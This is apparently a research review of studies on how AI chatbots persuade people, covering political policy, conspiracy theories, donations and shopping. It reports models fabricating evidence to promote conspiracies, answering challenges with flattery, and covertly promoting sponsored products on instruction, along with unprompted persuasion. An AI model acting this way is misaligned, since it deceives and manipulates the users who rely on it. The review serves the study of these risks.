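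Claude may also have persuaded people by means other than information. The people being persuaded rated it above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about. The largest differences were for helping people plan to act and for building up commitments, the two individual strategies that had produced the most signatures. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, because people who gave money might remember every part of the conversation more favourably. The fundraising experiment also didn't test a version of Claude that wrote at human speed and length, so it can't show whether Claude would have lost its lead there too.

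## Persuasion and the accuracy of what is said

A model that makes 37 fact-checkable claims to the parent who doubts phone bans may be very well informed, or it may have got a third of them wrong. Several of the teams that measured persuasion therefore also checked whether the claims were true.

### What happens to accuracy when models try to persuade

*Levers* used a model with web search to score 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. On a sample, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. If a score above 50 counts as accurate, 81% of the claims were accurate. Among open-weight models given the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, as one would expect if persuasion came from knowledge.

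Commercial models did not follow this pattern. In one experiment more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older. The more persuasive March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a share of accurate claims 12.5 points lower than the August 2024 version. The instruction to use facts and evidence also made the most persuasive models less accurate:

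| Model | Accurate claims under other instructions | Accurate claims when told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy in both experiments, but accuracy differed by more than 10 points between them, so the exact levels depend on the set-up.

For Llama models, picking replies with a reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training the models to copy persuasive conversations raised that share by 4.9 percentage points, but did not clearly make them more persuasive.

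The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The listener would hear about 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7, and 6.6 inaccurate ones instead of 0.9.

David Rand, a co-author, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. He thinks a model that needs a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones and uses weaker ones. Another result from *Levers* fits this. A Llama model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use made-up information than when they told it to use facts. But the instruction to make things up raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points,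 so this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

### Models arguing for opposing candidates

Lin and colleagues (Nature, December 2025) tested persuasion during real election campaigns. A model arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report in Vanguard. In Canada and Poland, models moved supporters of the other side by up to 10 points. About one in ten respondents in those two countries, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. All respondents knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI.

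Most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents. Rand thinks this is probably because the models reproduce patterns in their training data, since many studies have found right-leaning material online to be less accurate. The gap could also arise if the fact-checker relied on sources that one side distrusts. Two voters who asked a model to argue for opposing candidates could get information of different quality without knowing it.

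According to Science News, Lisa Argyle, a political scientist at Purdue University, wrote in a commentary that such fabrications threaten the legitimacy of democratic government. The experiments only partly support this. Accuracy differed between the two sides, but models told not to use facts were far less persuasive, so campaigners would still have good reason to give their models real evidence.

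### Whether people notice false claims

In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether accurate claims alone could explain persuasion. Across the 13 groups of conversations, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variance in persuasive effect, compared with 89% for the total number of claims.

Suppose two persuaders each make 18 accurate claims, and one of them adds 12 false ones. The better fit for all claims suggests that the one who added false claims would do better, whereas both would do equally well if listeners ignored false claims. The gap between the two fits (89% for all claims and 75% for accurate ones) is only modest evidence, because it comes from 13 averages and any mistakes by the automated fact-checker would weaken the fit for accurate claims. But the researchers also found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same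 association with persuasion.

People were also poor at telling when a persuader was saying false things. Their suspicion that the persuader had lied barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones, so people's ratings of how much they learned are a poor measure of how well a model informed them.

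Some AI persuaders were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Even a model as accurate as a person would make more false claims, because it makes many more claims overall. If both were right 80% of the time, an AI making 37 claims would get about seven wrong, while a coached debater making four or five would get about one wrong.

Before talking with Claude in December 2025, a 45-year-old British woman completely opposed harsher penalties for peaceful protesters who block roads. Afterwards, she rated her support at 84.7 out of 100, although many of Claude's claims were inaccurate. The case comes from a news feature in Science, summarised in 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026). It is an extreme example, and it doesn't show that the inaccurate claims changed her mind.

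*AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) describes a Harvard study that asked professionals at Boston Consulting Group to challenge mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model used persuasive techniques such as flattery. A parent who questions a figure could get a more forceful defence of it instead of a correction.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

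The best-known evidence that AI can persuade people of something true comes from a 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories. In *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand describe how more than 2,000 believers explained a theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Belief fell by about 20%, and around a quarter of the participants no longer believed the theory.

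The model could answer a believer's own reasons with facts that few people would know in an ordinary argument. For example, people who think the US government planned the September 11 attacks often argue that jet fuel can't burn hot enough to melt steel. The model replied that this is true, but that burning fuel gets hot enough to weaken steel by more than half, which is enough to bring down a tower like the ones that were hit.

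虎嗅网 mentions that a flaw was later found in the team's analysis procedure, but does not explain what it was or whether it changed the results, so repeating the experiment with new participants is valuable. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reported two further experiments with 2,193 Americans in total, using GPT-4 in the first and GPT-5.2 in the second. The conversations again substantially reduced belief.

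The new experiments also tested why they worked. The researchers changed one feature at a time:

- They told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, or presented the conversation as a debate.
- They told the model to inform instead of persuade, or to keep its replies short, which roughly halved their length.
- They replaced the conversation with a single message written for that person.
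- They measured belief in different ways, for instance by leaving the participant's own evidence out of the statement to be rated. This checked whether people had given up the theory itself or only one argument for it.
- They told the model to persuade without using evidence or reasoning.

Only the last change substantially reduced the effect, which is strong evidence that facts and arguments mattered more than the AI's apparent neutrality or the back-and-forth of a conversation. The other features may still have had some influence. The researchers planned the first experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller drop.

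Differences in the restrictions and the subjects may explain why the result for short replies seems to conflict with the experiment in which a restricted AI lost its lead over debaters. That AI replied slowly and wrote about a fifth as much as usual, while the model in *Just the Facts* still wrote about half as much as usual. A believer who has named one decisive reason may also need only one good answer to it, whereas a person weighing a higher pension age may have several concerns.

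*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that AI could also reduce belief in conspiracies about very recent events, including an assassination attempt on Donald Trump, before much corrective evidence existed. It found weaker evidence that people stayed more sceptical about later conspiracies.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

In the 2024 experiment, the AI always argued against the conspiracy theory, so the results couldn't show whether it would have been just as persuasive arguing for a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91%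 of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The first three experiments used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the standard version, and the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The researchers also fact-checked the models' claims automatically and called a claim false if it scored below 40 out of 100. Changes in belief are in points on a 100-point scale:

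| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for: change in belief | Arguing for: false claims | Arguing against: change in belief | Arguing against: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. The standard version promoted them as readily as the version without safeguards. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 99% confident after the standard model supplied invented evidence.

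In the first experiment, more than a quarter of the model's claims for the conspiracies were false, yet people rated it about equally unbiased whether it argued for a conspiracy or against one. When it argued for one, they rated its arguments as stronger and felt it gave them more new information, and their trust in AI also rose more. These people already thought the theory was partly believable, so they may simply have found a model that agreed with them more pleasant to talk to.

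Telling the model to be truthful made it about two thirds less persuasive when it promoted conspiracy theories, but barely affected its persuasiveness when it argued against them. The model made almost as many relevant, checkable claims with the instruction (an average of 12.0 per conversation) as without it (12.6), which suggests that the content of the claims matters as well as their number. A false theory has few true facts in its favour, so a truthful model has less evidence to cite. Political policies usually have some good evidence on both sides, which may be why the link between accuracy and persuasion was weaker in the studies of policy.

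Even the truthful version raised belief by 4.6 points, though only 5.9% of its claims were false. This may be because a model can mislead people with accurate statements by leaving out others.

Truth had some other advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against a conspiracy, compared with 7% when it argued for one. After a second conversation in which people were told that the AI had misled them and its false claims were rebutted, their belief was 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% confident about the aircraft ended at 10%. In the fourth experiment, arguing against a conspiracy greatly improved the social media posts people wrote, while arguing for one had little effect on the posts.

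It is reassuring that people were willing to reconsider after the correction, but the correction came immediately, from a model that had information about which claims to rebut. A campaigner who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would not provide one. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, so developers can prevent much of this in the models themselves, but protection varies between companies. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested how readily models argue for harmful positions and found that newer GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had become worse.

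The two sets of experiments suggest that people respond to evidence but often can't tell whether it is real. On average, truth had little advantage when the model was free to lie, but a large advantage when the model had to be accurate.

### Arguing well and judging an argument

A persuasive model may also be unable to judge the arguments it makes. de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. The people debated either ChatGPT or GPT-4 Turbo with added rules for debating, such as when to ask for a reason or concede a point. They rated GPT-4 Turbo's persuasive skill at 3.8 out of 5, and 11% said it had changed their position. For ChatGPT, the figures were 3.1 and 3%.

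Five professional annotators then judged each argument on questions such as whether it gave reasons and whether those reasons were relevant, and picked a winner for each debate. Four other models did the same: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 MoE and DeepSeek R1. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, compared with 0.86 among the annotators on the questions about arguments. The models often marked a speaker as giving no reasons when the annotators found some. They were also less consistent, picking the player they gave the most points as the winner 55% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people.

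de Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can debate convincingly without showing that it understands the debate. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because they deliberately used different models as judges and debaters. It therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo failed to understand its own arguments. The best judge, GPT-4o, also reached 0.6 when deciding whether reasons were consistent and relevant, which is well above chance. Disagreement about who won says less, since the annotators agreed with one another at only 0.41 on that question.

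All of these models are now old, and the result may not hold for GPT-6 or Claude Fable. Newer models do better at some related tasks. For example, GPT-5.5 usually agreed with people about which of two research reports was better. This suggests progress, but comparing reports is different from breaking a debate into its arguments, so it is still unclear whether today's most persuasive models can judge a debate as well as they can take part in one.

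### Good news for reason, or too many claims to check

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes the finding that models persuade mainly through evidence and argument. If people ignored facts that conflicted with their politics, a model that supplied facts would have little effect on them. Stafford argues that models persuade the same way people do, and compares them to books, which can also be full of lies. Readers can consult other people, the news and fact-checkers, and will stop trusting a source that proves unreliable. Over time, this should favour whoever has the more truthful case.

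*Just the Facts* supports the first part of this argument. Its participants changed their minds when they received relevant evidence, and a single message or a shorter conversation was enough, so overwhelming them with text can't be the whole explanation. The successful corrections also show that people can abandon a false belief that an AI has just given them.

The second part depends on people finding out that a model was wrong. In the experiments they rarely did so without help, and those who had heard more falsehoods trusted AI more afterwards. Someone who asks a model about a subject because they know little about it will find it hard to notice its errors. Stafford accepts that models may generate statements based on how they sound, regardless of whether they are true, and expects trust to fall in the long run. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test that.

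According to 虎嗅网, Jennifer Allen of New York University compares the models' approach to a "Gish gallop", a debating tactic in which a speaker makes so many claims that the opponent can't answer them all. Checking a claim takes much longer than making it. If the parent needed three minutes to check each of 37 claims, checking them all would take almost two hours, while the conversation lasted about 14 minutes.

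A second model can do some of this checking. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change after consulting either one AI adviser or two that argued opposite sides. Their judgments were 4 to 10% more accurate with two advisers. People who already held mainstream views gained the most, up to 15.2% on COVID-19 claims, but sceptics who had started out wrong also moved toward the accurate answer, by 4.7%.

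## How long persuasion lasts and how far it reaches outside experiments

Most of the persuasive effects described so far were measured within minutes of a conversation. A parent who comes to support a phone ban during a 14-minute chat may have changed their mind back by the time the school decides. Outside an experiment, most parents would also never start the chat, because nobody would be paying them to.

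### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited back everyone whom the AI and the expert persuaders had talked to, as well as the control group. Of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on British policies, 2,782 returned and rated the same policies again. The median gap was ten months for the experiments with laypeople and debaters and five months for the one with canvassers. These are the persuasive effects, in percentage points, for the people who returned:

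| Persuader | Right after the conversation | At the follow-up | 95% interval at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's effect was small but still detectable, while the human effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lead over people had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Hackenburg and colleagues calculate that the AI kept 14% of its effect and people kept 5% of theirs. This is weak evidence that the AI's arguments last better, because the uncertainty intervals for both figures extend to about 25%.

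The effect on donations did not last either. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the people who returned received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect this time. The difference between them was 1.4 points (interval −2.2 to 5.0), well below the original lead of 14.7 points.

The researchers preregistered the four experiments, meaning they published their plans in advance, but they did not preregister the follow-up. They did reuse the statistical models from their earlier plans, which left them less freedom to choose an analysis that gave favorable results. In the policy experiments, people who had talked with the AI were about as likely to return for the follow-up as those who had talked with a person, so dropouts probably don't explain the AI's remaining lead.

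An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness toward the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, although they had a reason to expect it would. The AI's long, rapid messages gave people little time to think of objections, and opinions people adopt without much thought tend not to last.

### Follow-ups after weeks

Earlier studies followed up with participants sooner and usually found that more of the effect remained. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on British political opinions remained after a month. David Rand told AFP that about half remained, according to Vanguard. In the experiment on the 2024 American election, roughly a third of the effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature.

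Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that American states charge their residents. Five weeks later, 57% of Claude's effect and 56% of the video's remained, averaged across three questions. But on the question about fees alone, an initial rise in support of about 13 percentage points had shrunk to about 5, or 38% of the original effect. The share that lasts therefore depends partly on what researchers ask, and a difference of 20 points between two studies may only reflect their choice of questions.

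The effect on belief in conspiracy theories seems to last longer. The 2024 experiment with GPT-4 Turbo still found the effect two months later, according to its abstract, as quoted by 虎嗅网. This may be because a believer who has lost the main reason for a theory doesn't soon find another, whereas someone who has become more favourable to a higher pension age keeps hearing arguments against it. No study has tested this explanation by following both kinds of belief over the same period.

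Some effects fade much sooner. OpenAI tested how spoken conversations with an AI affected party preferences among more than 3,800 Americans. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the effect was only 0.8% a week later. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgments after about two weeks, but only 47 people completed that study.

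### From one conversation to a whole population

A persuader changes nobody's mind without first getting their attention. Suppose, as an illustration, that a campaign for phone bans shows a million parents an advert inviting them to chat with a model. Two percent start a chat, half of those stay long enough to hear the case, and the chat raises support for a ban among them by 10 percentage points:

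1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 1,000 new supporters

The 1,000 new supporters are one in a thousand of the million parents. If 40% of the effect lasts a month, 400 supporters remain. A video that all million parents watched would add the same 1,000 by raising support by only 0.1 percentage points.

Doubling any of these numbers doubles the result, but some have more room to grow than others. The share of parents who start a chat could in principle rise fifty-fold, from 2% to 100%, but the chat's effect could not, because that would take it to 500 percentage points and the maximum is 100. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about digital media in general, citing research in which messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

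The best-known figure for how many people would take part comes from an August 2026 news feature in Science about a study by Chen and colleagues. According to 虎嗅网's summary of the feature, Yale researchers advertised on Facebook and offered a dollar to anyone who would discuss politics with an AI. The advert in the study reached 8,253 people. Of these, 102 (1.2%) wrote at least one message to the chatbot, and 73 (0.9%), the number cited in the feature, wrote at least two.

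These response rates show how few people a campaign can expect to recruit through an ordinary advert, even when it pays them. Many of the other 8,000 people probably scrolled past without reading it, and more might have agreed if a friend, a campaigner or an app they already used had suggested the conversation. If each of the 73 conversations had the lasting effect of 5 percentage points that Chen and colleagues measured, the trial would have won over about four people.

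### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues used these trials to estimate what it costs to win over one voter with a chatbot or with a conventional advert:

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, with an unpaid invitation on Facebook's owner Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
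| Chatbot, with an invitation that offers $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, with participants from a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The published version gives a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

The comparison depends heavily on how much of the video's effect is assumed to survive outside the experiment. The video and the chatbot had the same lasting effect in the experiment, but participants had to watch the video, and real viewers may look away. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because earlier studies had found that campaigns persuade few people and that experts overestimate persuasion. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect.

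Using the median answer, the advert's lasting effect would be 0.7 points and each persuaded voter would cost about $7, far less than with a chatbot. The chatbot's estimated effect probably needs to be discounted too, because the people who came from Meta were less willing to engage than the paid participants in the experiment. The estimate is therefore poor evidence that chatbots are cheaper, although it is useful for identifying which numbers matter.

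Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. The survey site had about 110,000 active American users, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and win about 21,000 votes. If half of American adults saw the invitation on Meta, the chatbot could win about 57,000. Chen and colleagues suspect this estimate is too high, because people may respond more readily to a university than to a campaign.

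Newer models have changed part of this calculation. In the 2025 study, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign adverts. In Chen and colleagues' later comparison of seven models, they were more persuasive. Doubling the lasting effect would halve the cost per voter, but a more persuasive model does not by itself make anyone more likely to answer an advert.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

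Someone who controls an assistant can try to persuade its existing users without having to buy their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Some of the influence chatbots have on users may be unintended.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (April 2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra looked for persuasive techniques in everyday advice. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts about mental health, marketing, politics and general knowledge into questions, and had models play both the user and the assistant in 6,000 conversations. They told the assistant to persuade in some conversations and gave it only minimal instructions in the rest. Another model checked the assistants' messages for 40 techniques.

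The models were not instructed to persuade, but 7,654 of their 7,657 messages used at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same posts. The models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their messages, compared with 22.6% of the human replies. People relied more than the models on negative emotions and personal experience. In conversations about mental health, the models often offered encouragement.

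The figure of nearly 100% is less alarming than it sounds because the list of techniques includes giving reasons, citing evidence and encouraging someone, which most good advice does. Poungpeth and colleagues also used simulated users, so they could not measure whether anybody's opinion changed.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) did measure opinions, in an experiment where about 600 people either held a spoken conversation with a model or were in a control group. The conversations shifted opinions even when the model was not told to persuade, and the size and direction of the shift depended on the position the model took. An assistant can therefore influence people even when nobody is running a persuasion campaign, although this result covers only single conversations.

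People may also resist an assistant less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it.

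Chen and colleagues, however, found no difference in persuasion between a Claude that said it was an AI and one that claimed to be human. Their subject was immigration, on which people may have firmer opinions than on exercise. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting economic misconceptions when people perceived it as politically biased.

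### Choosing a book with a chatbot

Shopping removes both obstacles described so far, because the customer starts the conversation and the effect has to last only until the purchase. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue to receive after the experiment. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 or Qwen3.

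| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

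The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if the person noticed no promotion. If people chose at random, 20% would pick a sponsored book, so the search page had almost no effect, and neither did replacing it with a neutral chatbot. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people did raise the share who picked a sponsored book, and it worked about equally well with all five models.

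The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. Labels may still help a little, but they clearly did not bring choices back to normal. Hiding the intent made the persuasion harder to notice but cut its effect by about half, measured from the 20% of sponsored choices expected by chance. A company that wanted to avoid detection would therefore lose some sales, at least with these instructions.

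The readers did not seem to regret their choices much. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in place of the book, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in each group that had faced persuasion. One reason for the apparent lack of regret may be that the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were as good as the others on average. A shop that promoted its worst or most expensive products could do more harm, but its customers might also resist more.

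Choosing a free e-book is an easy decision, and few people have a strong preference among unfamiliar titles, so the result may not apply to choosing a mortgage or voting. But Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

### Limited attention and repeated conversations

Simon argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part. He says getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still, and he expects both to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. The Yale advert supports his point about attention. The UK AI Security Institute also says it is unclear whether people would choose to have the long, information-heavy conversations that worked best in its research. According to 虎嗅网, Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who has studied AI persuasion since 2022,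 thinks people may already be closer to the upper limit of how far anyone can persuade them than to the lower limit.

This argument is weaker for a company whose assistant people consult every day than for a campaign that has to interrupt them, because the company already has their attention and perhaps their trust. Campaigns are also looking for other ways to reach voters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with them.

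Whether small effects would add up depends on how often people talk and how quickly they forget. If each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of the total effect remains after a month, one conversation a month would bring the effect to 10, 14 and then 15.6 points just after each one, and it would never pass 16.7. With four conversations a month and the same rate of forgetting, it could approach 49 points. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which is unlikely once the person has heard the best arguments.

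There is little evidence on repeated persuasion, and it is mixed. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank with each further question. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them, but they tested only single conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

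*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help show whether persuasion builds up over repeated conversations. Italian adults discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks, and reported after each session how far their opinions had changed. The paper describes the data but does not report whether the effects built up. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations. This dropout fits Simon's view that attention is scarce, but each session required ten exchanges on a subject the researchers had chosen, and people who quit the study may still ask their own assistant for advice every day.
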